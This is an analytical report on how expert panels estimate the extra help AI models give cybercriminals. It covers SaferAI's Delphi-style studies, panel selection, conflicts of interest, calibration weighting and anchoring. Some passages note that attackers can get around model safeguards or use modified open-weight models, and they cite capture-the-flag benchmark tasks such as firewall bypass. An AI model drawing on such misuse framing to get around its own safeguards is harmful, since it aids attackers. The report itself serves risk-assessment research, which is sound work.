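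Evaluators could partly address the critics' objections by recording more during the tests they already run. The median successful attack on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and such figures help to show whether criminals would find the attack worth the money. Counting the alerts a model sets off would help to show whether it can avoid detection, and having people of different skill levels direct it would show how much expertise it requires. Cost, detection avoidance and required expertise are three of the four adoption factors in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework.

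## Who sits on the panels

Evaluators usually ask a panel of experts what a test result means for a real attacker. The answer calls for at least six kinds of knowledge:

| Expert | What they are best placed to judge | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive operators, whom companies pay to break into their networks | How much effort a step takes and whether it is feasible | How a less skilled or poorer attacker would manage |
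| Malware analysts | How hard malicious software is to develop | Projects that attackers abandoned |
| Threat-intelligence analysts | Whom attackers choose, and how they behave | Attackers nobody has detected |
| Defenders | Whether a company would notice an intrusion and react in time | The intrusions they missed |
| AI researchers | What a model can do, and how it might improve | How criminals organise their work |
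| Forecasters | How to turn mixed evidence into a probability | The technical details that make a step hard |

Few people cover all six, because people in each job see a different part of the evidence. A malware analyst sees finished programs and has to guess how many failed attempts came before them. An operator knows how long a break-in takes a professional team, which may be a poor guide to how long it takes a three-person gang.

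Evaluators tend to ask questions that need several kinds of knowledge at once. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a SaferAI pilot study in which cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware with help from a model that could solve a given puzzle. To answer well, an expert would need to know how hard malware is to write, how skilled such groups are, what defences they face and what the model can do.

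The participants noticed gaps in their own knowledge. They asked the organisers what level of defence to assume, how good the average group was at using language models, and how much time that group had. A defender could have helped answer the first question, and a threat-intelligence analyst the second. One participant found a puzzle very impressive without understanding every stage of it, and another worried that they were overrating a task because they were bad at Java.

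Evaluators can instead divide the work. The pilot took its baseline probability from professional forecasters in a separate study and asked the cybersecurity experts only how AI would change it. Halstead and Righetti reported the answers of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters separately in their worm survey. The wide gaps between the two groups' answers suggest that a mixed panel's result could depend heavily on how many of each the organisers invited.

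### The published panels

Three projects asked panels directly about cyberattacks or their steps: SaferAI's pilot, its later study of nine scenarios, and Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs. Two others covered wider subjects. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a short assessment written for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey about AI risks of every kind. Dashes in the table mark missing information.

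| Panel | Role | Invited | Took part | Employers | Pay | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI pilot | Estimate AI's effect on one step | 20 | 11 accepted, 7 answered everything | Companies, research institutes, government bodies | $200 | Nine names and employers |
| SaferAI later study, estimators | Estimate AI's effect on one ransomware scenario | 43 | 9 | — | — | Selection criteria |
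| SaferAI later study, advisers and reviewers | Choose scenarios, check figures | — | 4 scenario advisers, 1 reviewer per baseline model, 1 reviewer of the figures from language models | — | — | Numbers and roles |
| Google DeepMind | Estimate the cost of 13 past attacks | — | 10 | Google | — | All ten names |
| National Academies | Assess AI's effect on cybersecurity | — | 3 authors, 5 outside contributors, 5 reviewers | Universities, companies, government bodies, a think tank | — | Names, affiliations, funder |
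| MIT | Rate 24 AI risks | — | 272 | Universities, companies, governments, AI safety institutes | — | Kinds of employer |

A result can be based on fewer people than took part. In the pilot, two of the eleven who accepted could not attend, and two left after the first hour. The team also excluded two experts' responses because conversations after the workshop confirmed that both experts had misread the question.

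The paper's appendix lists estimates from seven experts for the first two tasks and from five for the last three. The two with missing answers are probably those who left early. The two who misread the question were probably left out of the appendix, which would account for all nine attendees. If so, readers cannot check how much excluding them changed the results.

Five people gave the estimates for the three hardest tasks. The organisers had split the workshop into two groups, which disagreed about how much the AI model would help. On these tasks, one group had three people and the other had two.

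Small panels are normal in this kind of work because experts are scarce and busy. Murray and colleagues cite a review that found no agreed minimum size for a Delphi panel but noted that panels rarely have fewer than ten members. Both SaferAI panels had fewer than ten.

### Who says yes

About 55% of the people SaferAI invited to the pilot accepted, compared with 21% for the later study. The pilot was a two-hour workshop, while the later study required up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with ranges and reasons. The workload probably explains much of the difference, although the team may also have approached different people.

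The pilot offered participants $200 for two hours, which was a weak incentive. Google DeepMind valued its experts' time at $2,000 a day, or about $500 for two hours, and some participants could not accept payment at all. People who take part anyway may be unusually interested in AI risk.

A panel's views could differ greatly from those of the experts invited to join it. Suppose half of the invited experts think AI will greatly help attackers and half doubt it. If 30% of the first group accept and only 10% of the second, three quarters of the panel will think AI will greatly help attackers.

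The bias could also go in the opposite direction if the people who see AI-assisted attacks every day are too busy to join. No cyber panel appears to have published a comparison of those who accepted with those who declined, so low acceptance is a plausible source of error of unknown size and direction. Organisers could easily estimate both by putting one question from the study to everyone who declines the invitation.

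SaferAI approached experts who had an established track record or experience of similar studies. Experienced participants are less likely to misread the questions, but inviting them back means that successive studies rely on the same people. At least three of the nine named pilot participants, Asher Brass, Omer Nevo and Adam Swanda, are co-authors of the later report. If the two studies agree, some of the agreement may come from the same people repeating their earlier judgments.

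### One employer

All ten people on Google DeepMind's panel were offensive-security staff at Google. This had some advantages, since they work with the kind of expert whose effort they had to estimate and could presumably speak more freely among colleagues than in front of a competitor.

The drawback is that colleagues may make the same mistakes. They use similar tools, learn from the same incidents and are used to the same resources. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *r*, and each expert is equally reliable, averaging their estimates reduces the error only as much as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

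*effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.1, a panel of ten is about as informative as five independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, the panel is less informative than two independent experts, and adding more equally correlated experts could never make it more informative than two.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for a cyber panel, so the formula shows only how much a shared employer could have mattered. Google DeepMind could roughly estimate the actual effect by giving the same case studies to ten operators from ten other companies.

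The pilot had a milder version of the problem. Its nine named participants came from six organisations, with two each from Cisco, the French research institute Inria and the UK's AI Security Institute. SaferAI put colleagues in different groups, which stops one employer from dominating a discussion, but this does not make their estimates independent when the team pools the groups.

The experts' employers may also have a stake in the answer. Google develops the model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, and it sells security services through Mandiant, so it could benefit from either a reassuring result or an alarming one. Cisco sells security products, and Irregular sells evaluations of AI models. Nothing suggests that any of these experts adjusted their estimates to suit their employers, but readers need to know who employs them to consider the possibility.

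### Advisers who become authors

SaferAI's later report has twenty authors, eleven of whom work at other organizations, including Cisco, Irregular, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. Two of those eleven, Eric Clay and Sevan Hayrapet, had commented on the design of the pilot workshop. The author list does not show which of the eleven advised on scenarios, reviewed figures or gave estimates. In the pilot, Pierre-François Gimenez was both a participant and one of the paper's five authors.

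Authorship is a fair reward for weeks of work, and it identifies advisers who might otherwise be anonymous. But someone who helped build a threat model and shares credit for it can't check it independently. They may find it awkward to say that the whole approach is wrong, and they have already had the chance to remove whatever they disliked.

Only one expert reviewed each baseline model, and Murray and colleagues say that they typically accepted the reviewer's changes. They were right to take the advice seriously, but one reviewer's mistake could become the figure from which the team measured uplift. A second reviewer who was not an author would help, especially if the team published the two reviewers' disagreements.

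### What experts cannot say

Some of the best-informed people cannot share what they know. Government staff may have seen classified records of state attacks. Investigators who help companies recover from breaches sign confidentiality agreements. Firms that trade in exploits have commercial reasons to keep quiet about prices and supply.

Experts who cannot share what they know can decline to take part or give a number without a reason. Unexplained numbers can cause problems in a Delphi study. An expert who knows from a classified case that an attack is easier than it looks may be unable to explain an outlying estimate, and the others may reasonably ignore it. The expert might even move towards the group's estimate to avoid drawing attention.

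The published record does not show how often experts rely on evidence they cannot share. In the pilot's appendix, 10 of the 29 initial estimates have no written reason. Participants had seven and a half minutes per task, so haste is a more likely explanation than secrecy, but either could explain a blank cell. Organisers could let experts tick a box when they rely on evidence they cannot share. They could then check whether those experts' estimates differ from everyone else's without seeing the evidence.

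A panel whose members all work for one employer or all hold security clearances can discuss more of the evidence than an open panel can, but its members are less independent and outsiders can check less of that evidence. An evaluator could reasonably run both kinds of panel and compare their estimates.

### Two institutional models

The National Academies and MIT took almost opposite approaches to collecting expert opinion about AI.

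The National Academies use rapid expert consultations for narrow topics with an existing body of evidence. A few specialists write each one and give their own views. Nadya Bliss, Giovanni Vigna and Paul England wrote one of these consultations. Bliss runs a national security institute at Arizona State University, Vigna directs an institute on AI and cyber threats at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and England is a consultant who used to work at Microsoft Research. They also took advice from five outsiders, including the chief of Texas Cyber Command and a researcher at Google.

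The National Academies kept the reviewers separate from the authors. Under the Academies' guidelines, reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, whether or not they agree with the result. The authors receive the comments without the reviewers' names, and one or two external experts decide whether the authors have addressed them properly. The Academies publish the reviewers' names but keep their comments confidential. For this consultation, the Academies add that the five reviewers did not see the final draft and were not asked to endorse its conclusions.

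This arrangement is stronger than having one expert check the numbers, and cyber panels could easily copy it. Its weakness is that outsiders never learn what the reviewers objected to, so a reader cannot tell whether all five were satisfied or whether one thought a central claim was wrong.

Conflicts of interest are harder to assess. The National Academies' main conflict policy covers committees that develop findings, conclusions and recommendations. They said in advance that this consultation would contain no formal ones, so the policy as worded does not seem to apply, although they have other policies for other kinds of work. The front matter and acknowledgments give affiliations and name the funder, a family fund, but contain no conflict statement.

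*AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that the consultation calls for investment in AI-enabled defence, and two of its three authors run university institutes in closely related fields. A disclosure would let readers weigh this kind of interest, though it is not evidence of bias, and specialists without such ties would be hard to find.

According to BioEdge, a 2016 review in *PLOS ONE* found that 6 of the 20 members of a National Academies panel on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the panel's report did not disclose. The Academies then decided to print disclosures in the reports themselves, as The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* describes. They adopted a new policy in September 2021, but POGO (2021), a US watchdog group, still considered it too weak. The crop review counted the conflicts on one panel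 but did not measure how much they changed its conclusions, and there is no comparable count for any cyber panel.

MIT's survey used the Delphi method with 272 experts, including academics, government policymakers, risk managers at financial companies and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. They rated 24 risks across ten areas of harm and 14 sectors of the economy. The panel is too large for any one employer to dominate, and its ratings can show how specialists from different fields rank cyberattacks against other risks, such as disinformation.

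The survey puts cyberattacks in the same category as weapons development and other uses of AI to cause mass harm, so an expert who rates the category highly may be thinking of pathogens. It also has no questions about attackers' skills or the steps of an attack, so it cannot validate a threat model for ransomware, and adding participants would not change that.

### Weighting experts by their record

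SaferAI gives every expert on its panel equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

For each seed question, an expert gives three values: one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over twenty questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect one true answer below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest.

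Cooke measures how far the actual results depart from this pattern:

*D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)*

Here *pᵢ* are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and *sᵢ* are the shares that occurred. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, organisers multiply *D* by twice the number of questions and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

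An expert scores about 0.62 if, of twenty true answers, 2 fall below the expert's range, 8 in its lower part, 8 in its upper part and 2 above it. If the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, the score is about 0.0001, because the truth fell outside the range half the time instead of the expected tenth.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving extremely wide ranges that convey almost nothing, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. In the example, the second expert would have practically no influence unless their ranges were thousands of times more informative.

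This can be an uncomfortable result for a panel of nine, since one or two people may end up with nearly all the weight. It also matters which seed questions the organisers choose. A malware analyst could do badly on questions about how often companies pay ransoms and still be the best judge of how long malware takes to write. A cyber panel would probably need separate questions, and perhaps separate weights, for each kind of expertise:

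- For offensive operators, the median time that professional testers took on an unpublished cyber range.
- For malware analysts, the number of working days a security team spent building a harmless test program with a given set of features.
- For threat-intelligence analysts, the share of ransomware cases in a forthcoming industry report that began with a stolen password.
- For defenders, the time a company's security team took to notice a recent authorised test attack.
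- For AI researchers, the share of a private set of tasks that a newly released model solved.
- For forecasters, a mixture of all of these, with background material to read first.

None of the cyber panels described here appears to have used seed questions. SaferAI checked whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, but that compares experts with each other, and the whole group could be wrong. Halstead and Righetti came closer by including superforecasters, but those forecasters earned their records mostly on other subjects, so their records are only indirect evidence that they can judge exploit development.

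The main objection is that seed questions concern things that have already been measured, while the panel has to judge what attackers would do with a model that may not exist yet. An expert who knows last year's ransomware statistics might still have poor judgement about AI. Seed questions about the results of unpublished trials, in which people attempt tasks with and without a model, would be closer to the panel's task because these trials measure uplift directly.

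Seed questions also take up experts' time. Twenty of them would add 40% to a first round of 50 estimates, in a study that four out of five invited experts already turned down. Ten would take less time but would identify only the very overconfident experts.

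## How panels are questioned, and what they have answered

The wording and order of questions can change experts' answers. SaferAI has twice asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change an attacker's chances, first for one step of an attack and then for a whole ransomware attack. It published enough detail about both studies to show where the questions may have influenced the answers.

### Answering alone, then talking, then answering alone again

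When experts settle on a number in person, the most senior or confident one may decide it, while someone who knows better stays quiet. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer privately, read the group's answers and reasons, usually without names, and then answer again. Many Delphi studies repeat this until the group roughly agrees.

SaferAI used a modified Delphi method called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Panelists give private estimates in two rounds, with one discussion in between, and don't have to reach a consensus.

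| Stage | What happens | Error it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Everyone receives the same scenario, evidence and definitions | Experts answer different questions without noticing |
| Private first estimate | Each expert writes down numbers and reasons alone | Experts copy whoever speaks first |
| Shared reasons | Everyone sees the group's estimates and the reasons for them | Experts overlook evidence that only one of them has |
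| Discussion | A facilitator concentrates on the largest disagreements | Ambiguous wording and weak arguments go unchallenged |
| Private second estimate | Each expert revises the first estimate or keeps it | Experts give way in front of colleagues |
| Mathematical aggregation | The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula | The group settles on a compromise that hides disagreement |

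Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues, which found that discussion under the IDEA protocol made answers more accurate. Murray and colleagues also follow advice to keep groups to about five people, because larger groups tend not to use everyone's opinion. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they can find out, so they have to assume that discussion also helps with questions about criminals using a hypothetical AI model.

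The protocol also specifies how to ask for each number. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues list four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. Starting with the extremes makes experts look for reasons why the value could be very low or very high, whereas experts who start with a best guess may just add a little on each side. Experts also choose their own level of confidence, which may be easier than working out a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

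### The pilot: one step of an attack

SaferAI's pilot, published in March 2025, used a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large US company in the S&P 500. The group sends targeted phishing emails, gets into the company's systems and installs malware. It then moves through the network, gains administrator rights, and steals data or money or collects a ransom.

Murray and colleagues divided this scenario into six parts but asked the experts about only one, the group's chance of developing and deploying the malware. They chose it because writing malware depends heavily on coding skill, which several benchmarks measure.

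The organisers took five tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. First solve times for the five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the organisers asked the experts to suppose it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and to estimate the group's chance of creating malware with that model. The experts had to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to the model and could use it in any way. The organisers also gave them the professional forecasters' baseline of 25%.

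Each task took 15 minutes. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading about the task and writing a first estimate with a short reason, five minutes looking at each other's estimates and discussing them, and two and a half minutes revising.

The paper's appendix lists individual answers, including five experts' estimates for every task. Averaging those five experts' answers gives the following results:

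| Task | What it involves | First solve time | Average first estimate | Average final estimate | Lowest and highest final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | Analysing a malicious script | 7 min | 29% | 27% | 25.5%, 28% |
| Network Tools | Exploiting a memory flaw | 42 min | 38% | 36% | 27%, 45% |
| Unbreakable | Getting round limits on input | 123 min | 36% | 35% | 30%, 45% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | Escaping a restricted environment | 244 min | 44% | 48% | 33%, 60% |
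| Frog WAF | Getting past a web firewall | 330 min | 57% | 58% | 38%, 75% |

The probability estimates did not rise from the second task to the third, although the fastest human team took about three times as long on the third. The experts' reasons suggest that they considered more than solve time. One called the third task tedious and thought it needed less creativity, and another suspected that its solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty.

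### What the discussions changed

The appendix contains 29 pairs of first and final estimates. The experts changed their estimate in 19 of the pairs, but by more than five percentage points in only four.

The largest change was on the easiest task, where one expert went from 75% to 30%. The expert gave no written reason, but 75% was so far from everyone else's answer that it was probably a misunderstanding, which discussion should catch. On the fourth task, another expert went from 40% to 55%, and the other two who answered in that group finished at 60%. This expert may have learned something from them or may have simply deferred to them. Asking for a written reason with the second estimate as well as the first would help show which.

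The pilot's schedule also made the private estimates less independent than they look. The experts discussed each task before moving on to the next, so only their first estimates for the first task came before any of these discussions. By the second task, they already knew how their colleagues thought. Alongside a first estimate for the last task, one expert wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about a task's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network.

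The experts may also have been estimating different things. The question was about creating malware, but the step in the scenario also included deploying it. Some experts considered whether the malware would escape detection. One raised their estimate partly because the model might help the group move around the network, which belongs to the next step. If SaferAI had also asked about that step, it could have counted the same help twice in the total.

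### From a forecast to a claim about the present

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. Those models could consistently solve most tasks with first solve times of up to about half an hour, which put them between the first two tasks in the table. The researchers estimated that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise the chance to 40–65%.

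None of the five experts who assessed the hardest task gave a final answer within that second range. Two answered 38% and the other three answered 70% or 75%, a split that matched the two discussion groups. The range therefore describes uncertainty about the average, not what a typical expert believed. The question also did not cover all of Cybench, which has four tasks with longer solve times than Frog WAF, including one of about 24 hours.

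In March 2025, the 40–65% figure was a forecast about a model that did not yet exist. In SaferAI's second study, that December, Murray and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score at between 48% and 60%, depending on how they counted. The AI Security Institute's tests during 2026 show that models have improved a great deal since then, so the best current models can probably solve all or nearly all of Cybench, although results on other tests can't confirm this.

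If current models can do this, the experts' estimate now applies: a criminal group with full access to one of them should succeed at the malware step about 1.6 to 2.6 times as often as it would without AI. A high Cybench score would show only that a model met the condition in the question. The estimated increase would still rest on the judgement of five people, who had 15 minutes per task. Researchers could now test part of the estimate by giving a current model to some participants but not others, then comparing how well the two groups develop harmless test software with the same technical features as the malware.

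The figure also becomes less useful as models improve. A model that only just solves every task would get the same estimate as a much stronger one, because both would get the maximum score. Under SaferAI's own criteria, the best models should still score well below the maximum on a benchmark, so a new study would need harder tasks.

### The second study: a whole ransomware attack

The December study covered an OC3 group that attacks smaller companies, with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group has about ten people and $1 million in resources, and seeks a ransom of about $100,000.

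Murray and colleagues asked nine experts to estimate ten factors in their formula for annual harm, including the chance of success at individual steps. The experts estimated each factor for five levels of AI capability, with a benchmark task representing each level. The tasks came from Cybench for some factors and, for others, from BountyBench, which tests models on real software flaws that people have reported for rewards.

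Each of the 50 estimates in a full round required answers to all four IDEA questions, which meant 200 numbers and 50 written reasons. The experts did both rounds remotely, in their own time. Between the rounds, superforecasters ran an online workshop and questioned the experts about their reasons.

This design fixed two of the pilot's problems by giving the experts far more time and having them complete the whole first round before discussing any of it. But the workload created a new risk. At the pilot's pace of seven and a half minutes each, 50 first estimates would take more than six hours, and a tired expert may start filling in a pattern. Working remotely over a longer period lets experts take breaks, but they may still think less hard about the fiftieth estimate than about the first.

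### Agreement on skills, disagreement on criminals

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, their disagreement about quantities grew, while that about probabilities stayed roughly constant.

Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect the scales. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, no expert can say that AI will multiply its success rate by more than 1.67. But one expert can say that the number of criminal groups will double, and another that it will rise twentyfold.

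Another possible reason, based on the workshop notes, is that the experts disagreed about how criminals behave. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups because technical skill is not the main barrier. Many attackers are affiliates, who use another group's ransomware and must first be accepted by that group. LockBit, a well-known ransomware group, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to manage without an affiliation by using old ransomware code that is already public. Some replied that a gang needs a known name for its threats to be credible.

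They disagreed in a similar way about the number of attempts. AI could do much of the slow technical work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, but groups might not want to attack more often if doing so attracted attention.

Two experts could agree completely about what an AI model can do and still disagree about these questions. Knowing that a model can solve a harder coding puzzle barely helps in judging whether criminals will trust a newcomer or how much they fear arrest. Evidence on how past groups recruited members and chose their workload would probably help more with these factors than a better benchmark would.

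The experts had more relevant evidence when they estimated the chance of getting into a network. They generally agreed that a model that could solve only the easier BountyBench tasks would hardly help. The harder tasks involved flaws that could themselves let an attacker in, so some thought a model able to solve them could bring the chance of success close to 100%.

### Do experts know when they are out on a limb?

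Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, reasoning that someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues should be less certain. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened with distance, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

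The results ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore much less certain when they disagreed with the group, but disagreement made almost no difference to at least one expert's certainty.

A low correlation does not prove that an expert is overconfident. An expert who has investigated dozens of ransomware cases may have good reason to give a narrow range far from the average.

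The measure also has a technical weakness. The IDEA questions let experts choose how confident they are in each range, but the team measured each range's width as the highest value minus the lowest. For the same underlying uncertainty, a range an expert is 60% sure of should be narrower than one they are 95% sure of. Converting all the ranges to the same confidence level first would make the comparison fairer.

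### The supplied baseline

In both studies, SaferAI gave the experts a baseline and asked how AI would change it. This saves time and ensures that everyone measures uplift from the same point, but it can also cause anchoring, where people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described people who watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

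The pilot's answers are consistent with anchoring. Of the 29 first estimates, 11 were within five percentage points of the supplied 25% baseline, and none was below it. One expert answered 25.1%, which can only be a small adjustment to the baseline. Starting from the baseline is sensible if it is right, since the organisers wanted to know what AI would add.

A wrong baseline makes an expert's estimate hard to correct. Suppose an expert raises a 25% baseline to 30%, and researchers later discover that the true baseline was 10%. They could correct the estimate to 12%, keeping the ratio, or to 15%, keeping the difference. They cannot tell from the estimate which correction is right, and the expert might have given a different number altogether starting from 10%.

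In SaferAI's test of its review process, one expert objected to three falsified probabilities, after Murray and colleagues had warned him that the scenario might contain false numbers. For the step of running malicious code, the team had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%. He called this "probably a little high" and suggested about 60%. The team points out that this is closer to the original, but his objection was mild for a number 35 points above the team's own estimate. He may have believed 60% all along, or the false number may have pulled his estimate upwards.

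In the December report, Murray and colleagues accept that a finished model may bias its reviewers. To address this, they suggest having several experts build their own models and then work towards a consensus, which would cost more.

An easier check would be to ask each panel member for a private baseline before revealing SaferAI's. This would add only ten estimates to the December study. It might also have explained an odd answer in that study, where one expert's value for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline without AI. The expert may have ignored the baseline, as Murray and colleagues suggest, or may have disagreed with it and had no obvious way to say so except through the estimate.

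### The hardest task a model can solve

The pilot's question did not specify whether the model could solve the hardest task once or every time. Murray and colleagues later defined this to mean that the model solves the hardest task, and everything easier, more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at anything harder.

This gives the experts a clear picture, but it assumes that a model's skills rise together, and real models' skills develop less evenly. SaferAI ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, mostly with the help of a language model. The best result it had at the time came from OpenAI's o3, which was allowed three attempts at each task and solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

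To decide which expert estimates applied to this model, Murray and colleagues added up the positions of the five tasks it had solved, which gives 113. They then added up positions from the easiest task onwards and stopped before the total passed 113. The first 14 positions add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three that were supposedly much harder. SaferAI therefore applied estimates of what criminals could do with a consistent model to one whose results were very uneven.

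Using only five capability levels adds another error. SaferAI judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve roughly the first 20 of Cybench's 42 tasks. The human panel had assessed the tasks ranked 11th and 24th but none in between, so SaferAI used the estimates for the 11th. The December study's estimates for current models may therefore be too low for factors that relied on Cybench.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that models do not solve tasks in the order of the ranking and call their method an approximation. They also tell experts to consider what else a model that can solve a task could probably do, rather than focus on the exact skills the task requires. This is reasonable advice, since solving puzzles is not itself a threat. But it makes each expert answer two questions at once: what else the model can do, and how much that would help the attacker.

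In the pilot, one expert doubted that solving the third task meant a model could do other, more useful things. Another thought that a model able to solve it could be broadly helpful to attackers. Their final estimates were similar, at 40% and 45%, even though they disagreed about what the model could do. Organisers could ask separate questions about AI and about crime, starting with a short list of skills the attack requires, to see which of these subjects a disagreement is about.

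### When every task is harder than the last

The pilot presented its tasks from easiest to hardest, and some participants felt this pushed them to raise their estimate with each task. In the December study, the experts received all the task descriptions at once. The total risk implied by their answers rose steadily with task difficulty, and Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole list may have encouraged this.

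The estimates can reasonably rise with task difficulty. Under the instructions, a model able to solve a harder task could also solve all the easier ones, so it should be at least as useful to an attacker. But the estimates may rise too steeply, because an expert who sees five tasks in order of difficulty may feel that each deserves a higher number than the last, and so spread the answers out.

One expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one factor. The repeated estimate could be right rather than careless if the factor depends on something that AI does not change, such as how many attacks a group dares to carry out.

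The estimates also rose more steeply for factors linked to BountyBench than for those linked to Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to its factors, or that the five tasks chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. But if experts were merely spreading their answers across whatever list they received, a narrow range of tasks would produce nearly as steep a rise as a wide one. Organisers could test this by giving some experts five tasks of similar difficulty and others five that vary widely in difficulty.

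They could also shuffle the tasks or start with the hardest, neither of which would take more of the experts' time. Giving each expert a single task would be the cleanest test, because no expert could compare tasks, but a panel of nine would then give only one or two answers for each level.

### Full access to the model

Both studies assume that the attacker can use all of the AI model's capabilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by running a modified model with published weights. The answers therefore describe what happens if safeguards fail, and aren't estimates of what a typical criminal group will achieve after a model's release.

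Murray and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people can still get around the safeguards on even the leading models, so determined attackers can reach most of the models' capabilities. They add that the method could include a separate factor for the chance of getting access, which will matter more as safeguards improve.

That factor would have to apply only to the uplift, not to the whole probability of success. Suppose full access raises a group's chance of success from 25% to 50%, but only 40% of groups get access. Multiplying 50% by 40% gives 20%, which is lower than the chance without AI. The 60% of groups without access still succeed 25% of the time, so the correct average is 35%.

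The chance of access also changes over time, because the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months. Assuming full access may therefore be pessimistic when a company releases a well-protected model, but nearly accurate by the following year. People with access also differ in how well they use the model, so an evaluator who wants comparable answers has to tell the experts how skilled a user to assume.

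## How judgements are recorded and combined

An elicitation can produce hundreds of answers from each expert, which the organisers have to combine into one estimate of risk. Others can check that estimate only if the organisers also recorded how each expert reached each answer.

### What one record needs

In an invented example, an expert estimates that an OC3 group using a certain AI model would get into a small company's network in 40% of attempts. The expert gives 30% and 60% as the lowest and highest plausible values, and is 70% confident that the true value lies between them. A full record of this answer has eight parts.

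| Part of the record | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|
| Exact wording of the question | Whether the expert estimated the quantity that the formula needs |
| Assumptions about the attacker, target, defences and access to AI | Whether two experts who disagree had the same attack in mind |
| Evidence shown, including any baseline | Whether the answer rests on a mistake or on old data |
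| Lowest and highest plausible values | Whether a colleague's answer is one the expert considers possible |
| Best guess | Which part of the range the expert finds most likely |
| Confidence in the range | How this range compares with another expert's |
| Rationale | Whether the reason supports the number, and belongs to this step of the attack |
| Answers from both rounds | Whether the experts agreed before the discussion or only after it |

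The wording also has to make clear what the range describes. SaferAI wants the expert's uncertainty about the average success rate, not the variation between attackers. An expert could be fairly sure that the average is near 40% and still believe that some attackers almost always succeed and others almost never do. If the expert gives the spread between attackers instead, the range will be much too wide.

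SaferAI's test with falsified estimates shows why the record should include the evidence behind an estimate. Murray and colleagues published their original baseline for the step of running malicious code (50%, with a range of 20% to 90%), their reasons for it, and a warning that the source material was weak. One reason was that 6% of a security vendor's alerts in the first quarter of 2025 concerned suspicious scripts. They credit this figure to an article from August 2024, so either the date or the source must be wrong. Readers can notice the error only because the record includes both the figure's date and its source.

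The falsified version raised the estimate to 85% and cited the same 6%, this time as evidence that defenders rarely notice malicious scripts. Because the same statistic can be used to support two very different estimates, the expert has to explain how a source leads to the number as well as name it.

Inconsistent percentile labels can make an estimate ambiguous. The team's table marked the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, but the reviewer used the labels "5th/mode/90th" when he suggested 40%, 60% and 80%. It is therefore unclear whether he thought the true value had a 5% or a 10% chance of exceeding 80%.

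### Putting ranges on the same scale

Experts choose their own level of confidence under the IDEA protocol, so organisers have to convert the ranges to one level before comparing them. A common way is to stretch or shrink each side in proportion:

*new lowest value = best guess − (best guess − lowest value) × (desired confidence / stated confidence)*

*new highest value = best guess + (highest value − best guess) × (desired confidence / stated confidence)*

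The organisers convert the invented answer from 70% to 90% confidence by multiplying each side of its range by 90/70, or about 1.29. The lower side grows from 10 percentage points to 12.9 and the upper side from 20 to 25.7, so the new range is about 27% to 66%.

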